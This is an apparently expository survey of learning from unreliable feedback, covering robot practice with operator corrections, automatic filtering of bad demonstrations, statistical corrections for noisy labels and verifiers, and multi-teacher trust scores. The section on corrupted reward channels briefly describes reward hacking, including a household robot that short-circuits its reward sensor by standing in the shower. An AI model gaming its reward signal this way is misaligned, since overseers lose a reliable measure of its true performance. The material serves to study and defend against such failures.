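Amin and colleagues compared a model trained only on demonstrations with the same model after further training on the robot's own attempts and the operators' corrections. For the hardest laundry items and for espresso, the further training more than doubled the successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

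These gains combine the effects of labels and corrections, except for T-shirts and shorts, where the researchers used no corrections. For that task, they collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, so the second round mostly improved speed. Box assembly took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

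Another experiment tested whether labels could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing upwards. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier model fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, the 1,200 attempts would have taken up to 67 hours. A person can judge a folded shirt in seconds, so the robot's practice probably took far more time than the labelling.

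The way Recap uses the labels also mattered. The researchers used two established methods to train other models on the data they had collected for T-shirts and shorts. One method gives little weight to actions with low advantages. The other, PPO, is a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Both performed far worse than Recap and improved little, if at all, on the model's starting point.

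All these results come from the company that built the robots' model. People still have to label the attempts, take over when necessary and reset the scene.

Researchers elsewhere have since adapted the method for humanoid robots in shops. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the GR00T model, which has separate parts for perception and movement. As in the original method, the value function labels the robot's own actions, and every human correction counts as positive. The robot needs the value function only during training, so the labelling doesn't slow it down in use.

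The labels on individual actions are only as reliable as the value function that produces them. *SimPT* (2026) tries to improve them with two standard statistical techniques. Cross-fitting scores each attempt with a model that wasn't trained on it, so the score can't reflect a memorized outcome. Low-pass filtering smooths rapid jumps in the predictions, which would otherwise produce spurious positive and negative labels. The refined labels led to better policies in simulation and on a real robot, though the results still depended on the task and the scene.

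*SimPT* also replaces the human operator in simulation. When the robot fails, a program uses a map of the task's stages to guide a scripted expert to a point where it can recover. On seven simulated tasks, this expert recovered more often and in fewer tries than one that used fixed intervals. Most of the training methods the researchers tested produced better policies from recordings collected this way.

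### Filtering demonstrations without a teacher

Sojib and Begum think it is unrealistic to expect people who teach a robot at home to label or rank their own demonstrations. Their method, BED (Behavior Cloning for Error Detection), searches for bad demonstrations automatically. They assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and that good ones resemble each other while bad ones go wrong in different ways.

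BED gives each demonstration a weight w between 0 and 1 and trains a policy to imitate all of them. The weights and the policy change together to reduce

loss = Σ wᵢeᵢ + k(mn − Σ wᵢ)²

Here eᵢ is the policy's average squared error on demonstration i, n is the number of demonstrations, m is the share the user believes are good, and k sets how strictly the weights must add up to mn. Suppose there are ten demonstrations and m is 0.8, so the weights should total 8. The policy's error is 1 on eight of them and 5 on the other two. Giving every demonstration a weight of 0.8 produces a loss of 14.4, while giving the eight a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0 produces a loss of 8. As a demonstration loses weight, it influences the policy less, so the policy's error on it tends to grow and its weight falls further. Additional terms can penalise demonstrations that follow an unusual path or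 end in an unusual place.

Sojib and Begum tested BED on 1,200 demonstrations, most of them by 15 people with no experience of robots. Some users fumbled but finished the task, others failed, and some demonstrations were deliberate failures, such as throwing the spoon on the table. The researchers report that an established imitation method learned a better policy after BED removed the demonstrations it identified as bad.

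This kind of filter takes no labelling effort, but it finds unusual demonstrations, which aren't always wrong. If most users push the spoon holder out of place, the filter will keep their demonstrations and may discard the one from the user who didn't. It may also remove a good but rare technique. A teacher who watches the recordings can recognise both cases. The user also has to guess m, and if the guess is too low, the filter will discard good demonstrations to meet it.

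A clumsy demonstration can even be useful. Sojib and Begum mention an earlier collection in which people took inefficient routes but eventually completed the task. Adding these recordings produced a more robust policy because they covered more situations, including some that a faultless demonstration would miss. Labelling a whole recording "wrong" would lose this benefit, while labelling its stretches separately could remove the mistake and keep the recovery.

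### Doing better than the demonstrator

Labels on stretches of a demonstration can also help a learner surpass the person or program it learned from. Suppose a task has ten stages, and the demonstrator performs each one well 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 11% of the demonstrations are good from start to finish, and a faithful imitator would do about as well. But most of the recordings of each stage are good, so a learner with labels showing which ones could, in principle, perform all ten stages well every time.

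The ball-intercepting robot did something similar, reaching 70% compared with its demonstrator's 62% while using only actions that came from the demonstrator. Recap can also combine the good parts of different attempts, even though its teachers label only whole attempts, because its value function scores the actions within each one.

On average over the four simulated tasks, CEILing succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 75% for a learner trained on 100 demonstrations. Neither learner surpassed the demonstrator, because those demonstrations were perfect. Chisari and colleagues attribute CEILing's advantage to the teacher correcting the robot in situations that its own actions had led to, while the 100 demonstrations contained only situations that an expert reaches.

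Physical Intelligence points out that pure imitation limits a robot to human speed and reliability, and hopes practice will eventually take robots past those limits. The published results compare the robots with earlier versions of the model and with other training methods, so they don't show whether the robots already outperform their operators.

A learner that chooses among recorded actions also can't select something that neither it nor the demonstrator has done. Recap widens the choice by recording the robot's own attempts, which vary a little each time. Amin and colleagues describe this exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot mostly repeats what already seems best. It finds new solutions only through random variation in its movements or when an operator takes over. That works if the demonstrations have already taught it to act sensibly, but a robot that never comes close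 to succeeding would collect only "failure" labels and have nothing to select from.

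## Labels that are wrong at random

Sometimes a label is wrong for no reason connected with the case, such as when the teacher's finger slips. Suppose every label has the same probability ε of flipping, whatever the teacher is judging and whatever happened to the other labels. The consistency C is then 1 − ε. With "right" written as +1 and "wrong" as −1, the average label for a good action is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−1) = 1 − 2ε

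If good actions are labeled +1 and bad actions −1, and each label is flipped with probability ε, the average label is 1 − 2ε for a good action and −(1 − 2ε) for a bad one. Random flips therefore weaken the signal without reversing it, as long as ε is below 0.5.

In the dock task, a robot trained with TAMER at ε = 0.4 would learn to predict an approval of about 0.2 for moving forward and −0.2 for stepping off, instead of 1 and −1. It would still move forward, because that action has the higher predicted approval.

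Flipped labels can improve the behaviour of a learner that adds labels to the task's reward, because flips reduce the average value of the labels but not of the task's reward. With correct labels, circling forever was worth 2.62 points and docking was worth 2, so the robot circled. At an error rate of 20%, each label counts for 0.6 of its value on average, which makes circling worth 1.57 and docking 1.6. The robot now docks, but only because the errors have weakened the praise that led it to circle.

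### How many labels a reliable verdict takes

A learner can recover the truth from unreliable labels by taking the majority of several labels on the same case. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the risk that a majority of n independent labels is wrong:

P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2ε)² / 2)

For a verdict that is at least 95% reliable, the right-hand side has to be 0.05 or less, which requires

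n ≥ 2 ln 20 / (1 − 2ε)², or about 6 / (1 − 2ε)²

| Error rate ε | Average label for a good action | Information per label (bits) | Labels for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 150 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 600 |

The information figures come from the formula 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε), which applies when the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand.

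Hoeffding's bound overestimates the number of labels needed. An exact calculation gives three labels at an error rate of 10% and about 67 at 40%, which is still more than a twentyfold increase. The volunteers who trained virtual dogs for Loftin and colleagues mislabelled about 8.5% of actions, for which the bound gives nine labels. Cederborg and colleagues assumed an error rate of 30%, for which the bound gives 38.

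With a budget of 1,000 labels, a teacher could settle 100 cases at an error rate of 10% but only six at 40%. Most learners don't need that many labels on the same case, because they generalise. In Tetris, for example, correct labels for holes on some boards could offset mistaken ones on others. The learner would still need enough labels overall for that to happen.

### The same learner with two budgets

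Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, measured this effect with Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH. A scripted teacher compared each action with an expert policy and then flipped up to 40% of its labels at random. In one task, Cart Pole, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it.

With unlimited labels, Deep COACH still learned Cart Pole when 40% of the labels were wrong, but it learned slowly. COACH multiplies each update by the label, so at that error rate the average update points in the correct direction but is only a fifth of its usual size. With a budget of 1,000 labels, which was enough to learn the task when all of them were correct, performance fell sharply as errors increased, and the learner eventually lost some of what it had learned.

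Reusing labels probably contributed to that decline. The learner stores its labels and draws batches of 256 from them, so it trains on each one many times. A flipped label stays wrong in the store, so training on it repeatedly doesn't average the error out.

Li and colleagues found the same difference in two other tasks. In Door Key, where the learner must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the score at a 40% error rate reached about 0.4 with unlimited labels and settled around 0.2 with a limited number. A report that an algorithm tolerates 40% noise therefore means little unless it also gives the number of labels.

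More labels don't help in the same way if an adversary chooses which ones to flip. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that gets one comparison per attempt, where an adversary may reverse a limited number of the comparisons. In the paper's guarantee, the loss from ordinary uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so this loss shrinks per attempt. The loss from corruption grows in proportion to the number of reversed comparisons. If the adversary reverses a fixed share of them, the guaranteed limit on the loss per attempt does not approach zero.

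### When the two kinds of error differ

Many judges make one kind of error more often than the other. A strict unit test rejects good programs but rarely accepts bad ones, while a polite user may do the reverse. Let p be the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong case gets a pass, and q the false-negative rate, the probability that a right case gets a fail. Let r be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

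A right case then scores 1 − q on average, and a wrong case scores p. The averages should be 1 and 0. Subtracting p brings the wrong case to 0 and leaves the right case at 1 − p − q, so dividing by that amount brings the right case to 1. The corrected reward is

(r − p) / (1 − p − q)

For a right case, r is 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q. The average corrected reward is

[(1 − q)(1 − p) + q(−p)] / (1 − p − q) = (1 − p − q) / (1 − p − q) = 1

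For a wrong case, r is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, which gives

[p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p)] / (1 − p − q) = 0

If p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Each corrected reward is still off, but the average is correct. If p and q add up to 1, the judge passes right and wrong cases equally often, so the labels carry no information about which cases are right, and the formula divides by zero.

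Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, took this correction from earlier work on classifiers trained with mislabelled examples and applied it to reinforcement learning. They proved that Q-learning with the corrected rewards converges to the best policy despite the errors. However, the corrected rewards vary more from one to the next, and their upper limit on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − p − q)². The factor is 1.6 when both error rates are 10% and 25 when both are 40%, which agrees with the Hoeffding calculation.

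### When the correction changes the result

The formula only shifts and stretches the reward, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher on average. If each attempt gets one verdict and the error rates never vary, the average raw reward is p + (1 − p − q) × the success rate. A learner that maximises this average also maximises its success rate, with or without the correction.

The number of verdicts can vary, however. Suppose a sensor checks after every step whether the robot has docked, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, and docking ends the attempt. A robot that never docks gets an average of 0.1 per step from false passes, which adds up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, while a robot that docks at once gets an average of only 0.8. With corrected rewards, waiting averages 0 and docking averages 1. The correction also matters when a learner weighs the labels against another reward or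 practises several tasks with different error rates.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar case in their version of Cart Pole, where every step earns 1 point and a perfect game scores 200. They replaced some of the rewards with −1. When 70% are replaced, the average reward per step is −0.4, so a learner does best by dropping the pole immediately. At that noise level, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm scored 17.2 when trained on the noisy rewards and 185.8 when trained on the corrected ones.

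The method can also estimate the error rates during training. It treats the most common reward seen for each state and action as the true one, then counts how often the rewards seen differ from it. This works only if the true reward for a given state and action is always the same. In the Cart Pole test, the estimated rates gave a score of 189.3, about as good as the score with the known rates.

Results on video games were less consistent. At a noise level of 0.3, the combined score on five Atari games rose by 119.8% with known error rates and by 80.8% with estimated ones. But with estimated rates, one game accounted for most of the gain, and the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

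*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends such methods to more kinds of error, including errors that change which policy is best. It divides a continuous range of rewards into intervals.

### Programmed checks for language models

In one analysis, more than 38% of the mathematical answers that a rule-based check rejected were correct (cited in Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*).

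That figure is a share of the rejections, whereas q is a share of the correct answers. Suppose a check rejects 200 of 1,000 answers, 38% of them mistakenly, and everything it accepts is correct. It has rejected 76 of 876 correct answers, so q is 9%. If it instead rejects 800 answers, again 38% of them mistakenly, it has rejected 304 of 504 correct answers, and q is 60%. The same check can therefore have a very different q with a weaker model or harder problems.

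Cai and colleagues estimate q during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that judges whether they were correct. Suppose the check accepts 200 answers and TinyV, after rechecking a tenth of the rejected ones, overturns five rejections. Scaled up to all the rejected answers, that is 50 mistaken rejections out of 250 correct answers, so the estimate of q is 20%.

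Correcting the rewards has no effect if they are then standardised, as they are in a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, each pass becomes 1.73 and each fail −0.58, whether the rewards start as 1 and 0 or as the corrected 1.29 and −0.14. This happens because the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and standardising removes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values directly into the update.

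They propose a second correction that needs only q. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by q and the update for a rejected answer by q − 1. With q = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. For a correct answer, the average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. For a wrong answer, it is −(1 − p − q), or −0.7 if p is 0.1. The model learns by moving away from wrong answers, which makes correct ones more likely. This version never divides by a small number, so its updates vary less.

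The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on six mathematics benchmarks. The errors here were the judges' own, not flips that the researchers added.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based check | Language model as judge | Check, with some rejections overturned | Check, with the correction for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
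| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction beat the plain check by 1.4 to 2.4 points for all four models. Replacing the check with a language model did worse every time, and left Llama weaker than before training. Overturning individual rejections helped only one of the four models. Some of the correction's advantage may come from skipping the standardisation.

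Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections with deliberately wrong error rates. The version that divides by 1 − p − q still worked well when the estimates were too low, but got worse when they were too high. If p and q are really 0.1 and 0.2 but the engineer assumes 0.2 and 0.3, the reward for a pass becomes 1.6 instead of 1.29, and the reward for a fail becomes −0.4 instead of −0.14. The version that uses only q was much less sensitive to wrong estimates. Both versions also helped in a test where q depended on the format of the answer, although that breaks their assumptions.

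### Agents that use a computer

An agent that operates a desktop computer often has no programmed check, because no simple rule can determine whether it has finished a task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) instead used a vision model as the teacher, which judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had succeeded. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and used known outcomes to measure p and q separately for macOS, Windows and Linux.

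The judge was least reliable on Linux. According to the published figures, it missed 52% of the successes and accepted 25% of the failures, so 1 − p − q was 0.23. With these error rates, the formula converts a pass to 3.3 and a fail to −1.1.

The researchers trained a separate agent for each operating system. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed on a public benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
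|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 |

The correction raised scores least on Linux, where the judge made the most errors and the corrected rewards varied most. When the researchers trained one agent for all three systems, the correction added only 1.4 to 2.0 points on each benchmark.

These agents got one verdict per attempt, so the correction shouldn't have changed which policy was best. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and stretching the reward makes no difference to such training methods in expectation, though it can affect their stability. Part of the gain may therefore come from the size of the updates. They also warn that p and q may change as the agent improves and reaches screens the judge has not seen.

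### Finding the wrong labels

The corrections above adjust the average of the labels but don't fix individual errors. If the two error rates are equal and the labels are +1 and −1, the correction only makes every label larger in magnitude. CANDERE-COACH instead tries to find the wrong labels and fix them.

It relies on a *classifier*, a small neural network that predicts whether the teacher should approve of an action in a given state. The classifier first trains on a few labels known to be correct. The learner then begins to act, and the system stores the teacher's unreliable labels. At each training step it does the following:

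1. It draws a batch of stored labels and has the classifier estimate how likely each one is.
2. It gives each label a loss, −log(estimated probability), and sorts the batch by loss.
3. It keeps the labels with the lowest losses. The share it keeps is one minus the known error rate.
4. It flips some of the labels with the highest losses, because the opposite of a wrong binary label must be right.
5. It trains both the policy and the classifier on the kept and flipped labels. The policy uses the COACH update.

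Suppose the classifier gives a move a 90% chance of being right. A "right" label then has a loss of 0.1, and a "wrong" label has a loss of 2.3. With an error rate of 30%, the system keeps the 70% of the batch with the lowest losses, so it probably won't keep the "wrong" label unchanged. The method relies on an observation from classifier research that neural networks learn consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions.

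Li and colleagues tested CANDERE-COACH on Cart Pole, Door Key and Lunar Lander, in which the learner has to land a spacecraft gently. They compared it with two versions of Deep COACH, running each ten times. Both versions started with as many correct labels as CANDERE-COACH. One received labels for randomly visited states and actions, and the other received the same set as CANDERE-COACH.

At an error rate of 30%, CANDERE-COACH beat both versions on all three tasks. At 40% it still had the best average results, but it was unstable on Cart Pole and scored below the threshold for a successful landing on Lunar Lander. For Cart Pole, it needed at least 20 correct labels at the 30% error rate and 25 at 40%. It needed at least 12 for Door Key and 150 for Lunar Lander.

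Flipping the suspect labels was essential on the harder tasks. A version that only discarded them didn't learn Lunar Lander at all. Continuing to train the classifier also mattered, because the learner keeps reaching new states. On Cart Pole, the classifier started from 25 correct labels, with 30% of the labels wrong in the feedback it filtered. When it stopped training after the start, about 70% of the labels it selected were correct, which is no better than using no filter. When it kept training, about 95% were correct. The same filter also helped TAMER with 30% of the labels wrong, but helped less at 40%.

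The method assumes that the engineer knows the error rate, that it never changes, and that right and wrong labels flip equally often. Each action in each state must also have exactly one correct label. The scripted teacher met all these conditions by design, and the correct starting labels came from the same expert policy. When Li and colleagues included errors in the starting set, the method still worked well at error rates of 10% and 20% but got worse at 30%. They left tests with people and with errors that depend on the situation to future work.

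### Asking several teachers

Another way to get more labels on a case is to ask more people. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, combine right-or-wrong labels from several teachers without knowing in advance who is reliable. The system gives each teacher a trust score, an estimate of the probability that their labels are correct. It starts at 0.5 and then follows

trust = (agreement + 1) / (agreement + disagreement + 2)

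Agreement and disagreement are running totals of how often the teacher's label matched the pooled verdict, with confident verdicts counting for more.

The system computes the pooled verdict as policy shaping does, but with a separate consistency for each teacher. Suppose a teacher with a trust score of 0.9 says "right" and two teachers with scores of 0.6 say "wrong". The weight for "right" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for "wrong" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the action is right is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although a simple majority vote would have labeled it wrong. Early in training, when the trust scores mean little, the system relies more on a vote weighted by trust.

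When the same case comes up again, the system asks the teachers again with a probability of one minus its confidence. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities of "right" and "wrong". In the example, the gap is 0.6, so the system asks again 40% of the time.

Guo and colleagues first simulated 50 teachers answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with about five answers per question. Their method was usually more accurate than voting, especially when some teachers were much better than others. When all teachers had the same reliability, below 75%, voting was slightly better.

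Five simulated teachers trained a learner on a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs. When the teachers' average reliability was 70%, the learner got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% when it had a single teacher. Asking the teachers after every action took around ten times as many labels as asking again only about doubtful cases, and it produced a worse policy over most of the range of reliabilities.

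Teachers can also disagree because they want different things. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 30 scripted users label clips of simulated robots "good" or "bad". The users differed in how much they valued qualities such as saving energy, staying steady and walking with a regular gait. The researchers then altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate several kinds of human lapse. Dividing the users into two, three or five like-minded groups and training one policy per group generally satisfied them better than training one policy for everyone or one for each user. Pooling everyone's labels means treating a minority's honest labels as errors, but one user provides too few labels to average out the real errors.

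### Teachers who share a mistake

MTIRL, like policy shaping, assumes that teachers' errors are independent. Suppose five teachers who are each right 70% of the time all learned the task from the same manual and share every mistake. When all five say "right", MTIRL calculates a 98.6% chance that they are correct, when the actual chance is 70%, so it asks again in at most 3% of cases. If a sixth teacher who hasn't read the manual correctly disagrees, MTIRL lowers its trust in that teacher.

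Shared mistakes can be hard to notice in a small group. Suppose the manual misleads everyone on 10% of cases, and the teachers err independently on the rest, so that each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of five is then right 83% of the time, compared with 84% if all their errors were independent. With 25 teachers, the majority would be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 90% with the shared mistakes, and adding more teachers can't raise it above that.

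## Labels that are wrong in a pattern

When a teacher has misunderstood the task, or several teachers share a misconception, collecting more labels from them only repeats the mistake. The learner may be unable to detect the mistake from the labels.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The dock task could have two versions. In the docking world, the robot's owner wants it in the dock, and the teacher labels 90% of its moves correctly. In the floor world, the owner wants the robot on the floor, but the teacher thinks the goal is the dock and labels only 10% of its moves correctly.

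| | Docking world | Floor world |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | Robot in the dock | Robot on the floor |
| Teacher's consistency C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of "right" for moving forward | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of "right" for stepping off | 10% | 10% |

An algorithm trained only on the labels receives the same input in both worlds, so it learns the same behaviour. If it learns to dock, it succeeds in the docking world and fails in the floor world. More labels don't help, because each one is equally likely in either world. By Bayes' rule, a learner that initially assigns 95% probability to the docking world will still assign it 95% after a million labels.

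A learner can't tell from the labels alone whether its teacher is usually right or usually wrong, so it has to assume something about the teacher. Advise does this through its estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct. Any estimate above 0.5 assumes the teacher is right more often than wrong, which is usually sensible because few teachers get everything backwards.

Knowing that a teacher is usually right doesn't show which labels are wrong. Suppose a maze has ten corridors and the teacher always misjudges exactly one of them. If the learner enters all ten equally often, C, the fraction of labels that are right, is 0.9. The labels are equally consistent with any of the ten being the misjudged one. A learner that follows the labels will be right about nine corridors, but if the misjudged one is the only way out, it won't learn to leave the maze.

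Another source of information can show whether a teacher's labels are mostly wrong. The learner built by Yamagata and colleagues also received the game's points, so it could detect a teacher with C = 0.2 and reverse the labels.

### The theory of corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of the two-worlds argument. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees an observed reward that may differ. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The boat race fits the same model, since the lagoon has a high observed reward but a true reward of zero.

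"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by *regret*, the amount of true reward a learner misses compared with one that knew the true rewards from the start. It proves that every learner's worst-case regret over all possible worlds is at least half that of the worst learner possible.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, so a state with a true reward of 0.8 in the original has 0.2 in the mirror. The corruption also changes, so that the observed rewards stay the same. The learner therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If it collects a true total of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

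Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any learner could collect in the original world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the learner's regrets are

- M − G in the original world
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world

The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger one is at least half of that. If the total reward over 100 steps can range from 0 to 100, a learner that collects 90 in the original world has a regret of 10 there and 90 in the mirror world.

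The theorem assumes that any true reward function and any corruption are possible, and that the learner sees only the observed rewards. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because these assumptions remove every connection between observed and true rewards. They assign rewards to states, while labels usually apply to actions, but they point out that this makes little formal difference. The theorem doesn't show how often real teachers make such mistakes.

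Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues constructed worlds in which at most two states are corrupt and the learner can go to any state and stay there. If n states could be corrupt, the regret per step can still approach 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 states. This holds both for a learner that maximises the observed reward and for one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward, as Advise treats labels. Both explore and then settle on one state, and that state is corrupt in one of the possible worlds.

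#### Looking from somewhere else

The learner can do better if it can find out about a state without being in it. For example, a robot whose sensor is faulty in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner can find the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from a place it knows to be reliable, such as a laboratory, or from more than 2q places when at most q of them give false readings. If two places are unreliable and the learner observes a state from five, at least three observations are correct, so the majority is right.

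Comparing several viewpoints works when the error depends on where the learner is, as with a faulty sensor. If the error depends on what the teacher is judging, all five viewpoints may produce the same error, just as five teachers who learned from the same misleading manual would. Everitt and colleagues say other assumptions probably suit mistaken human evaluations better.

#### Maximising less

A learner with no second source can still reduce the risk by not always choosing the highest observed reward. A *quantilising* agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and has the highest observed reward, while true rewards are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. A learner that maximises observed reward picks the corrupt state every time. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.968 chooses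 among about 32 states, so it has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one.

If a share c of the states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c, and the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

The bound on average regret is 0.06 when 0.1% of the states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are. The guarantee holds only if there are many good states and the learner can stay in whichever one it picks. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for tasks without such states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

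### Checking labels against the final score

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) use a simple hand-built reward function as the second source. They cite the theorem of Everitt and colleagues as the reason a learner with an unreliable teacher needs a second source. Their method, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), assumes that a teacher's accuracy depends on the situation. For example, someone who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits may label most movements correctly but approve unsafe ones near those limits.

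REPaIR uses the final score to estimate which labels are reliable, so the reward function has to be correct. It can be sparse, though, because the labels guide the learner at every step.

For each combination of state, action and label, REPaIR stores the highest total score of any attempt in which it occurred. Call this score B, and let L and H be the lowest and highest of all the stored scores. The trust in a label is then

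- (B − L) / (H − L) for a "right"
- 1 − (B − L) / (H − L) for a "wrong"

The system keeps a label if its trust in the label reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and drops it otherwise. With policy shaping, the researchers set the upper threshold at 0.35 and the lower at 0.05.

| Label | Best score with this action | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
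| "Right" | 84 | 0.95 | Keep |
| "Wrong" | −6 | 0.50 | Keep |
| "Wrong" | 54 | 0.20 | Drop |
| "Wrong" | 94 | 0.00 | Change to "right" |

REPaIR uses the best score because a good action can occur in an attempt that fails for another reason. If an attempt goes very well, none of its actions can have been disastrous.

However, an action can be wrong and do little harm. In the simulated test, the learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. It lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for ending correctly and lost 10 for ending too early. The best possible score was 94, and a learner that put in an extra object and took it out again could still score 92. With the range above, REPaIR would give a correct "wrong" label for that extra object a trust of only 0.01, so it would change the label to "right".

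The final score can also mislead REPaIR before the learner's first success. Giving up immediately loses 10 points, while trying for 50 moves and then giving up loses 60. Until an attempt succeeds, giving up immediately looks like the best action, and REPaIR would reverse a correct "wrong" label on it. Once an attempt has scored 94, the trust in that label rises to 0.52 and REPaIR keeps it.

#### Tests in simulation and on a robot

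The researchers used a scripted teacher that gave correct labels in a randomly chosen share of the states. They tested policy shaping plus REPaIR, with C fixed at 0.8, against ordinary policy shaping at ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.99. The table shows how many of those ten versions REPaIR beat, matched or lost to, based on total reward over 100 attempts.

| States with correct labels | REPaIR better | No significant difference | REPaIR worse |
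|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR therefore protects against a bad guess about the teacher's reliability, but an engineer who knows that reliability can do better by setting C to match. The comparison also includes some very poor guesses, such as C = 0.01 for a perfect teacher. The researchers also added REPaIR to two versions of TAMER+RL. With perfect labels, it did worse than five of the ten settings for one version and six for the other.

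With policy shaping, REPaIR did better than a learner without a teacher when at least 60% of the states had correct labels. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report no advantage when 40% or fewer did, even though REPaIR can reverse labels. A learner may be better off ignoring a teacher who is wrong that often.

Another test of REPaIR used a robot arm that moved over a four-by-four grid to grasp a cup. A camera system labeled a move "right" when it brought the gripper closer to the cup. The gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in 25% of the states and partly blocked it in another 12.5%, which made the labels in those states unreliable. For the final score, the robot checked whether its gripper could close fully. If it couldn't, the cup was in the way and the grasp had succeeded.

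REPaIR averaged 1,788, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Neither test used labels from people, so REPaIR's ability to correct human misconceptions remains unproven.

REPaIR also stores its scores separately for each state and action, so it can't yet apply what it learns about a teacher to similar states. Users must set its thresholds for each task and algorithm. Above all, it needs a correct final score, which is easy to define for grasping a cup but not for giving good advice.

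### Calibrating on a few clean labels

When nobody can write a reliable final score, a small set of carefully checked labels can serve as the second source. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to train reward models for language models. Each label applies to a single answer, and some answers are more likely to be mislabeled than others.

CleanRM uses the correction from the section on random errors, (r − p) / (1 − p − q), but with a false-positive rate p and a false-negative rate q that depend on the answer x.

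Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine the error rates p(x) and q(x), because different combinations of true quality and error rates can produce the same labels. CleanRM therefore estimates the error rates by comparing noisy labels with clean ones on similar answers.

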